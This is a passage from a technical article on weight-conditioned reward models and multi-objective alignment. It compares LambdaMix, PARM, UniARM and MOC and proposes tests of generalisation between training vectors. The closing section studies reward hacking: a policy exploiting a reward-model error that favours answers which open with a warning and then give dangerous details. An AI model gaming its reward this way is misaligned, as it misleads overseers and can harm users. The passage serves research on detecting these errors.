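LambdaMix barely responds to the weights unless they vary in both the adapter mixture and the objective. The table gives the hypervolumes from tests of this on Qwen3.5-9B, with the GDPO specialists for comparison.

| Training | Harmful questions | Maths with constraints | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
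| Mixture and objective weights vary together | 0.874 | 0.810 | 0.386 |
| Only the mixture varies | 0.814 | 0.662 | 0.324 |
| Only the objective weights vary | 0.796 | 0.632 | 0.324 |
| Neither varies | 0.820 | not tested | not tested |
| Five GDPO specialists | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.415 |

On the harmful questions, varying either part alone gave worse results than varying neither. The versions that did so used training effort on other vectors without becoming steerable. On the maths task, for instance, changing the mixture moved their accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, compared with 29 in full LambdaMix.

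Conditioned models can also lose to specialists, as LambdaMix did on the rewriting task when the objectives were standardised separately. Its hypervolume was 0.386, against 0.415 for the specialists, even though it had 11 settings to cover the front and they had five. Without separate standardisation, LambdaMix reached 0.438 and narrowly beat the GRPO specialists' 0.426. Reward scaling can thus change hypervolume by more than coverage raises or lowers it.

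### Why sharing can help, and when it can't

Dosovitskiy expected one network to replace many because networks trained for different trade-offs solve closely related problems. A reward model that learns to spot a factual error at weights (0.6, 0.4) can use that knowledge at (0.7, 0.3). How much this helps depends on whether the specialist could have learned the same thing.

A conditioned model could have a large advantage over a specialist if human judgements exist only under stated weights. With 5,000 comparisons at the anchor and 20,000 at neighbouring vectors, the specialist can properly use only the 5,000, while the conditioned model can train on all 25,000. If every pair has labels for each objective, however, a program can relabel the whole dataset for the anchor, and the specialist can train on as many pairs. Any remaining advantage has to come from regularisation, as Lieberman and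 colleagues suggest for their classifiers.

Policies can also benefit from feedback that reward models usually lack. LambdaMix's adapters learn from responses that different mixtures generate, and Karouzos and Aletras think this feedback on the adapters' joint behaviour may explain some of the improvement. A reward model trained on an existing set of comparisons gets the same responses whatever weights the program draws. LambdaMix's results therefore justify testing a reward model for an anchor gap, but not assuming that it has none.

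### Closing a gap at the anchor

A developer who finds a gap should first train the conditioned architecture with w fixed at the anchor, as in the LambdaMix control. If this version also does worse than the ordinary specialist, the architecture is causing the gap and changing the sampling won't help. If it matches the specialist, the gap comes from coverage. The remedies below follow from the argument about capacity, conflict and updates. The experiments supporting them used policies or other networks, not weight-conditioned reward models.

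**More adapter rank** makes sense when capacity is the problem. Going from rank 8 to rank 16 doubles the trainable parameters in each adapted matrix, so the model uses more memory, runs somewhat slower and overfits a small dataset more easily. The specialist should get the higher rank too, because if both models improve equally, the gap remains and capacity was not its cause. More parameters do not always help. In an automated comparison of summaries of 2,000 articles, CLP's attention-only version led rewarded soups by 9.5 percentage points, while the full version, which has far more conditioned parameters, led by 4.9.

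A narrower region reduces the conflict between gradients and puts more of the updates near the anchor, but the model is less accurate for users outside the region, where it has to extrapolate. The largest possible gain from coverage grows with the square of the distance from the anchor, so halving the region's width cuts the gain at its edge to about a quarter. A developer should narrow the region if users' preferences don't extend further, but should be reluctant to narrow it just because the model is inaccurate over a wider one.

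**An added loss at the anchor** leaves the region as it is and changes the priorities within it:

E[ ℓ(θ; w) ] + μ ℓ(θ; a).

Adding the anchor loss with weight μ gives, up to a constant factor, the same objective as reserving a share ρ = μ/(1 + μ) of the draws for the exact anchor, so μ = 0.43 corresponds to a share of 30%. Computing the anchor loss on every batch makes its gradient less noisy than occasional anchor draws would, but requires an extra pass through the network. The anchor loss differs from UniARM's second loss, which applies at every sampled vector and corrects the target there.

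When the network cannot fit everything, the added loss takes accuracy from the neighbours. A toy model with one shared parameter t shows the rate of exchange. Let the excess loss be t² at the anchor and (1 − t)² elsewhere. With a share ρ on the anchor, the best choice is t = 1 − ρ, which gives these results:

| Share on the anchor | Excess loss at the anchor | Excess loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
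| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Moving the first tenth of the training to the anchor lowers the anchor's loss by 0.19 and raises the neighbours' loss by only 0.01. Increasing the anchor's share from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers its loss by 0.16 but raises the neighbours' loss by 0.24. The numbers will differ in real networks, but the pattern holds whenever both losses are smooth and the model starts at the best compromise for the neighbours. Adding a small loss term for the anchor is therefore the least harmful remedy to try.

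**Fine-tuning at the anchor afterwards** starts from the finished conditioned model and continues training at *a* alone. It needs less training than a new specialist because the network has already learned both objectives. However, a network trained for long on one vector forgets what it learned about the others, as Abels and colleagues found with game-playing agents. Stopping early or mixing in some neighbouring draws limits both the forgetting and the improvement at the anchor.

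The developer can avoid forgetting by saving the fine-tuned adapter separately and using it only for requests at exactly a, but the scores then jump as soon as a user moves off the default. If fine-tuning shifts the margin between E and F by 0.1, the jump equals the correct effect of changing the helpfulness weight by 0.028. Most of the change a user sees when moving the weight from 0.70 to 0.69 would then come from switching adapters. Two adapters therefore suit a product where nearly everyone keeps the default, but not one where users adjust the weights in small steps and compare the results.

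## Testing generalisation between training vectors

A conditioned reward model can match a specialist at its training vectors and still be wrong between them. To detect this, a developer has to test the model at weights far from any used in training, on comparisons where those weights change which response is preferred. Few published experiments meet either condition, and most of those that do tested policies rather than reward models.

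### Holding out a region

The following procedure is a proposal based on the earlier arguments, not a published protocol.

1. Choose a region of the simplex to remove. With two objectives it can be a strip, such as helpfulness weights from 0.4 to 0.6. With more, it can be a ball, meaning every vector within some L1 distance of a centre.
2. Train the conditioned model outside the region. Redraw any vector that lands inside, including neighbours sampled around an anchor outside it.
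3. Train a second copy for the same number of updates with the region left in.
4. Train specialists at a few vectors inside the region, with several random seeds each.
5. Compare all the models at those vectors, using prompts that none of them saw in training.

The specialists show what accuracy is possible inside the region, and the second copy shows how much accuracy the first loses without draws from that region. If both conditioned models are less accurate than the specialists by the same amount, the cause is probably capacity or architecture, and more draws from the region won't help. If only the first is less accurate, it has failed to generalise across the gap.

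The test needs new prompts because relabelling puts the same pair in the training data at several weights. A model trained on a pair at 0.3 and 0.7 may roughly reproduce the right answer at 0.5 from memory, which is weak evidence of how it will do on a pair it has never seen. If the labels are overall human judgements, the developer also needs to collect new ones under the weights inside the strip.

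The average of the model's own margins at nearby weights provides another baseline. The weighted margin is linear in w, so if the margins at 0.4 and 0.6 are right, their average is the right margin at 0.5. A conditioned model that does worse at 0.5 than this average has learned a nonlinearity that shouldn't be there, and the developer could use the average instead.

Leaving a strip in the middle out of training tests interpolation over a known distance, while leaving out all helpfulness weights above 0.9 tests extrapolation. Geometrically, a model trained at the corners never has to extrapolate, as *One Model for All* argues, because every valid preference vector lies between them. But this also holds for a model trained only at the corners, so it doesn't show that a model is accurate between its training vectors. Repeating the test with wider strips shows how fast the error grows. Under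 the earlier bound for smooth models, doubling the width can quadruple the error that interpolation adds.

### Accuracy on the pairs that flip

If the correct label changes between the nearest anchor and the test vector for 8% of pairs, a model that labels every pair correctly at the anchor but ignores the change in weights still scores 92% at the test vector. Under the earlier assumption that half of all pairs conflict and their switching points are evenly spread, changing 8% of labels corresponds to moving the helpfulness weight by 0.16. For a move of 0.05, the same model would score 97.5%.

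The table compares it with two other invented models.

| Model | Accuracy on pairs that keep their label | Accuracy on pairs that flip | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change in weights | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| Follows the weights, with 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Overreacts to the weights | 88% | 100% | 89% |

The model with the highest overall accuracy is useless to someone adjusting the weights. The third model shows that accuracy on flipped pairs isn't enough on its own, because a model could get all of them right by reversing too many rankings.

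Flipped pairs are scarce, so the test needs a lot of data. Lin and colleagues kept 1,500 examples for testing. If 8% of them flip, that leaves 120 pairs, and an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If 2.5% flip, the margin is about 14 points. Adding conflicting pairs to the test set helps, provided the developer reports their results separately from the rest.

These pairs are also close to ties, which limits the accuracy any model can reach against human labels. In the earlier pair, E and F, the preferred response changes between helpfulness weights of 0.30 and 0.45. At 0.45 the correct margin is 0.23, so people judging under those weights would choose E about 56% of the time. Even a perfect model, which would always pick E, would match their labels only about 56% of the time. The specialists' accuracy on the same pairs is therefore a fairer standard than 100%.

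When soft targets are available, a developer can use every conflicting pair, including those that don't flip. The developer measures how much the model's margin changes between the anchor and the test vector for each pair, then fits a straight line to these changes as a function of the correct changes. A slope near 1 means the margin changes by about the right amount on average, and a slope near 0 means the weights have almost no effect on it.

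### Scores that drift with the weights

Raw scores from a weight-conditioned model are not comparable across weight vectors. Adding the same constant to every response's score leaves the margins between responses unchanged, and this constant, c(x, w), can depend on the prompt x and the weights w. For example, if c is 10 times the helpfulness weight, raising that weight from 0.6 to 0.7 adds a point to every response's score, although no response has improved. To remove c, subtract the average score of a fixed set of responses to the same prompt, computed separately at each vector.

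A policy optimised for one prompt and one vector is unaffected by the constant. In the standard solution that Lin and colleagues build on, the policy's preference for A over B is

log [ π(A) / π(B) ] = log [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] + [ r(A) − r(B) ] / β,

where π₀ is the original policy and β controls how strongly training holds the new one to it. The constant cancels, but the size of the margin does not. Suppose β is 0.5 and the original policy is equally likely to write A or B. A margin of 1 raises the probability of A, relative to B, to 88%, and a margin of 2 raises it to 98%. If a reward model's margins are twice too large at some vector, the policy there behaves as if β had been halved. The rankings are still correct, so an accuracy test would miss this.

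The comparison loss determines the size of the margins only where there is training data, so margins can be the wrong size in the gaps between training vectors. A simple check is to find, at each test vector, the multiplier t for which σ(t × margin) best matches the labels. It should be close to 1 everywhere, and a value of 0.5 means the margins are twice as large as they should be.

Margins can also shrink between corners even when the reward model is perfect. If two objectives' margins vary equally across pairs and are uncorrelated, the weighted margin at equal weights has 71% of the standard deviation it has at a corner. If their correlation is −0.5, it has 50%. A policy trained with the same β at every weight vector will then move less from its starting point at equal weights than at a corner.

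The number of objectives can have a similar effect. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steer a frozen language model with a method in which each objective sets how much of its reward to apply at every token. They prove that the resulting policy maximises the weighted reward minus two penalties, one of which is the divergence from the original model multiplied by the number of objectives. If the weights sum to one, going from two objectives to four doubles the penalty for a given divergence from the original model.

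### What published tests leave out

PARM and UniARM, the main reward models conditioned on numeric weights, have not been tested on a region of the simplex held out from training. Both draw their training vectors from the whole simplex and take their test vectors from a grid inside it. Randomly drawn training vectors rarely match a grid point exactly, but many fall close to one, so the reported results measure performance inside the training region.

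The tests with three objectives also provide little evidence about the middle of the simplex. Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both used 36 vectors, of which 30 give one objective no weight. None of the other six gives all three objectives equal weight.

#### MOC on unseen preferences

*One Model for All* comes closer to a proper test, though it tests a policy rather than a reward model. Its method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), trains on 11 vectors spaced 0.1 apart. For testing, He and colleagues drew the first weight at random from 0.01 to 1, in steps of 0.01, and arranged the vectors in four groups. They compared MOC with Rewards-in-Context, the earlier method that puts target rewards in the prompt. The table gives the hypervolume for each group.

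| Objectives | Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | MOC | 17.0 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Humour and helpfulness | Rewards-in-Context | 16.7 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | MOC | 15.0 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 15.6 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Rewards-in-Context | 9.5 | 10.4 | 9.3 | 9.7 |

Kendall's tau compares every pair of test vectors and is 1 if all the outcomes come in the order of the weights. MOC scored 1 in all eight cases, and Rewards-in-Context scored between 0.6 and 1. All the values are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with five vectors per group. A score of 0.6 would then mean that two of the ten pairs were in the wrong order.

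This is decent evidence that the policy changes in an orderly way between its training vectors, but only over small distances. No test weight can be more than 0.05 from a training weight, and unless the researchers removed repeats, one draw in ten would land exactly on a training vector. The new vectors also had no specialists for comparison.

*One Model for All* reports no significant loss of hypervolume at unseen vectors, but it warns against comparing these figures with those for the training vectors. On humour and helpfulness, MOC scored only 14.2 at the training vectors. The unseen vectors appear to do better, probably because their hypervolume was measured from a more distant reference point, so the hypervolumes can't show whether performance dropped.

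With three objectives and 11 vectors, Kendall's tau between each objective's weight and its reward was lower: 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. Some of that drop is expected, because an objective's reward also depends on how the remaining weight is divided between the other two.

#### Weights in an untrained model's prompt

*MATO* (Luo, Vu et al., 2026) tested language models that had not been trained on preference weights. The prompt gave the weights for helpfulness and humour, which were varied from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2, and two reward models scored the responses. The rewards were high, but the outcomes were poorly spread along the front. Policies trained for the two objectives had smoother, better-spread fronts but generally lower rewards.

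Luo and colleagues suspect that a model given all the preferences in a single prompt has trouble determining their relative importance. MATO instead runs the model once with each objective's description and combines the next-token probabilities according to the weights. During generation, it shifts weight towards objectives that the response has neglected. Its front was substantially better than those of the other training-free methods.

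This is a reason not to assume that a language model already understands "70% helpful". It is weaker evidence against putting weights in the prompt of a trained reward model, because MAESTRO's policy learned to follow weights written in much the same way.

#### One baseline, two results

Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues ran the same four methods on the same safety task, and most of their results agree.

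| Method | Hypervolume, PARM paper | Hypervolume, UniARM paper | Mean inner product, PARM paper | Mean inner product, UniARM paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.79 | 68.54 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 88.73 | 2.15 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 97.68 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 108.95 | 2.59 | 2.75 |

GenARM's mean inner product is the exception because it rose by 0.98, while those of the other three methods rose by about 0.2. The two papers used the same base model, adapter rank, learning rate, batch size and number of passes for GenARM. The clearest difference is the maximum response length, which was 1,024 tokens in the PARM paper and 512 in the UniARM paper. That might explain the smaller rises, but it is unlikely to explain GenARM's. The data split and the training run may also have differed.

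The lower figure looks like the outlier. When the same reward models guided a 65-billion-parameter model, GenARM scored 1.81 in one paper and 1.99 in the other. With the smaller base model, PARM leads GenARM by 1.79 on the first paper's figures and by 0.97 on the second's. Both are clear leads, but the first is probably an overestimate.

GenARM's hypervolume barely differs between the papers, so the difference in mean inner product may come from bad outcomes at a few vectors. These would lower the mean without affecting the hypervolume much, as long as outcomes at other vectors dominated them.

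### Measures that expose a local failure

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the best possible outcomes lie on a quarter circle of radius 10, and a perfect policy reaches the best one at each of 11 evenly spaced vectors. Two flawed versions of this policy fail only at equal weights. One returns the outcome meant for (0.6, 0.4), and the other returns (1, 1), which is very poor on both objectives. The hypervolumes use (0, 0) as the reference point.

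| Measure | No failure | Outcome for (0.6, 0.4) | Outcome (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 73.7 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Mean inner product | 8.30 | 8.29 | 7.75 |
| Span in helpfulness | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reversals | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Worst weighted reward | 7.07 | 6.93 | 1.00 |
| Largest preference gap | 0 | 0.14 | 6.07 |

Hypervolume drops by 3% whether the failure is trivial or severe, because it depends only on the front, which loses one point in both cases. The mean inner product falls further when the failure is severe, but averaging over 11 vectors makes the failure look small.

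Karouzos and Aletras use span and reversals to evaluate policies. Span is the difference between an objective's highest and lowest average scores across the test vectors. A reversal is a step that raises an objective's weight but lowers its average score. On helpfulness and harmlessness with Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had one reversal and the prompt-conditioned policy had five.

Each measure can mislead. A wide span can come from settings that nobody would want. On maths problems with a 27-billion-parameter model, a method that routes requests among adapters had a wider span in accuracy than LambdaMix (0.767 against 0.483) but a lower hypervolume, because the extra range was towards lower accuracy. Reversals can disappear because a policy stops responding to changes in the weights. On the rewriting task, standardising the rewards separately removed three reversals from LambdaMix, but five of its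 11 settings then gave identical scores. Small reversals may also be noise, as each average used one response per prompt.

For a reward model, we can count reversals on individual pairs, which is more direct and takes less work. If A wins on helpfulness and B wins on harmlessness, moving weight from harmlessness to helpfulness must raise A's margin over B. This holds for both the weighted-margin and the averaged-probability targets, however large the two preferences are. Any drop in A's margin is therefore an error, unless one of the labels is wrong. The check requires only a winner on each objective and no specialists.

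Lee and colleagues report the worst weighted reward for MAESTRO, which is the return at the vector where it is lowest. Averages over objectives can also hide failures. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each response from 1 to 5 on four preferences. With Llama-3.2-1B, the unmodified model and the Linear Alignment method both averaged 2.78, but their lowest grades across the four preferences averaged 1.69 and 2.11 respectively.

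The preference gap at w is the difference in weighted reward between a specialist policy trained for w and the policy being tested. Comparing against a specialist helps because a low return may only reflect conflicting objectives. For a reward model, the gap is the conditioned model's extra loss at w relative to a specialist, which extends the anchor gap to vectors that are not anchors. This measure is the most informative, but it requires the most compute because each tested vector needs its own specialist.

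For policies, we can find some of the gaps with little extra compute by scoring the outcomes from every test vector with the same weights w. If another vector's outcome scores higher than the policy's own outcome at w, the difference is a lower limit on how much the policy could improve there. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, PARM's response at a helpfulness weight of 1 scored 4.63 for helpfulness, while its response at 0.9 scored 7.68. On that prompt, a user who cared only about helpfulness got a response at least 3.05 points below the best possible.

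### When a policy optimises the error

Reward errors between anchors become more serious once a policy trains on them. Suppose that at (0.5, 0.5) a reward model gives 1 point too many to answers that open with a warning but then give the dangerous details. The original policy writes such answers 5% of the time, and everything else scores the same, so the average error on its ordinary output is only 0.05 points.

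By the formula above, optimisation multiplies the odds of those answers by e^(1/β). Their share rises from 5% to 28% with β = 0.5, and to 74% with β = 0.25, so the policy moves towards the answers that the reward model gets wrong. A policy trained only at the anchors would not show this shift, but a conditioned policy might also come to favour such answers at the anchors, because it shares parameters across vectors.

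Luo and colleagues found that policies trained on helpfulness and humour were more prone than training-free methods to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without writing anything meaningful. Their experiment did not isolate errors between anchors, but a policy could exploit those errors in the same way.

An adversary like MAESTRO's could make matters worse because it searches for vectors where the policy earns little reward. If the reward model scores too high in some region, that region would appear to need no further training. An offset in the scores that varies with w could cause the same error if the adversary compared raw scores.

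Holding the policy closer to the original model limits the damage from errors in the rewards, but it also makes the policy respond less to correct rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that, for their method, small reward errors have a limited effect on the final policy if the pull towards the original model is strong enough.

The direct test is to train two policies at a vector inside the held-out region, one with the conditioned reward model and one with a specialist reward model for that vector. Both should use the same β, and the developer should repeat the comparison at several values of β, since an error too small to notice under weak optimisation may have a large effect when optimisation is stronger. The responses should then be scored by people applying the stated weights or by reward models not used in training. Xie and colleagues used existing reward models both to label the training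 comparisons and to score the final text, so their test could not reveal those models' mistakes. Lee and colleagues found a mistake of this kind using a second harmlessness model.
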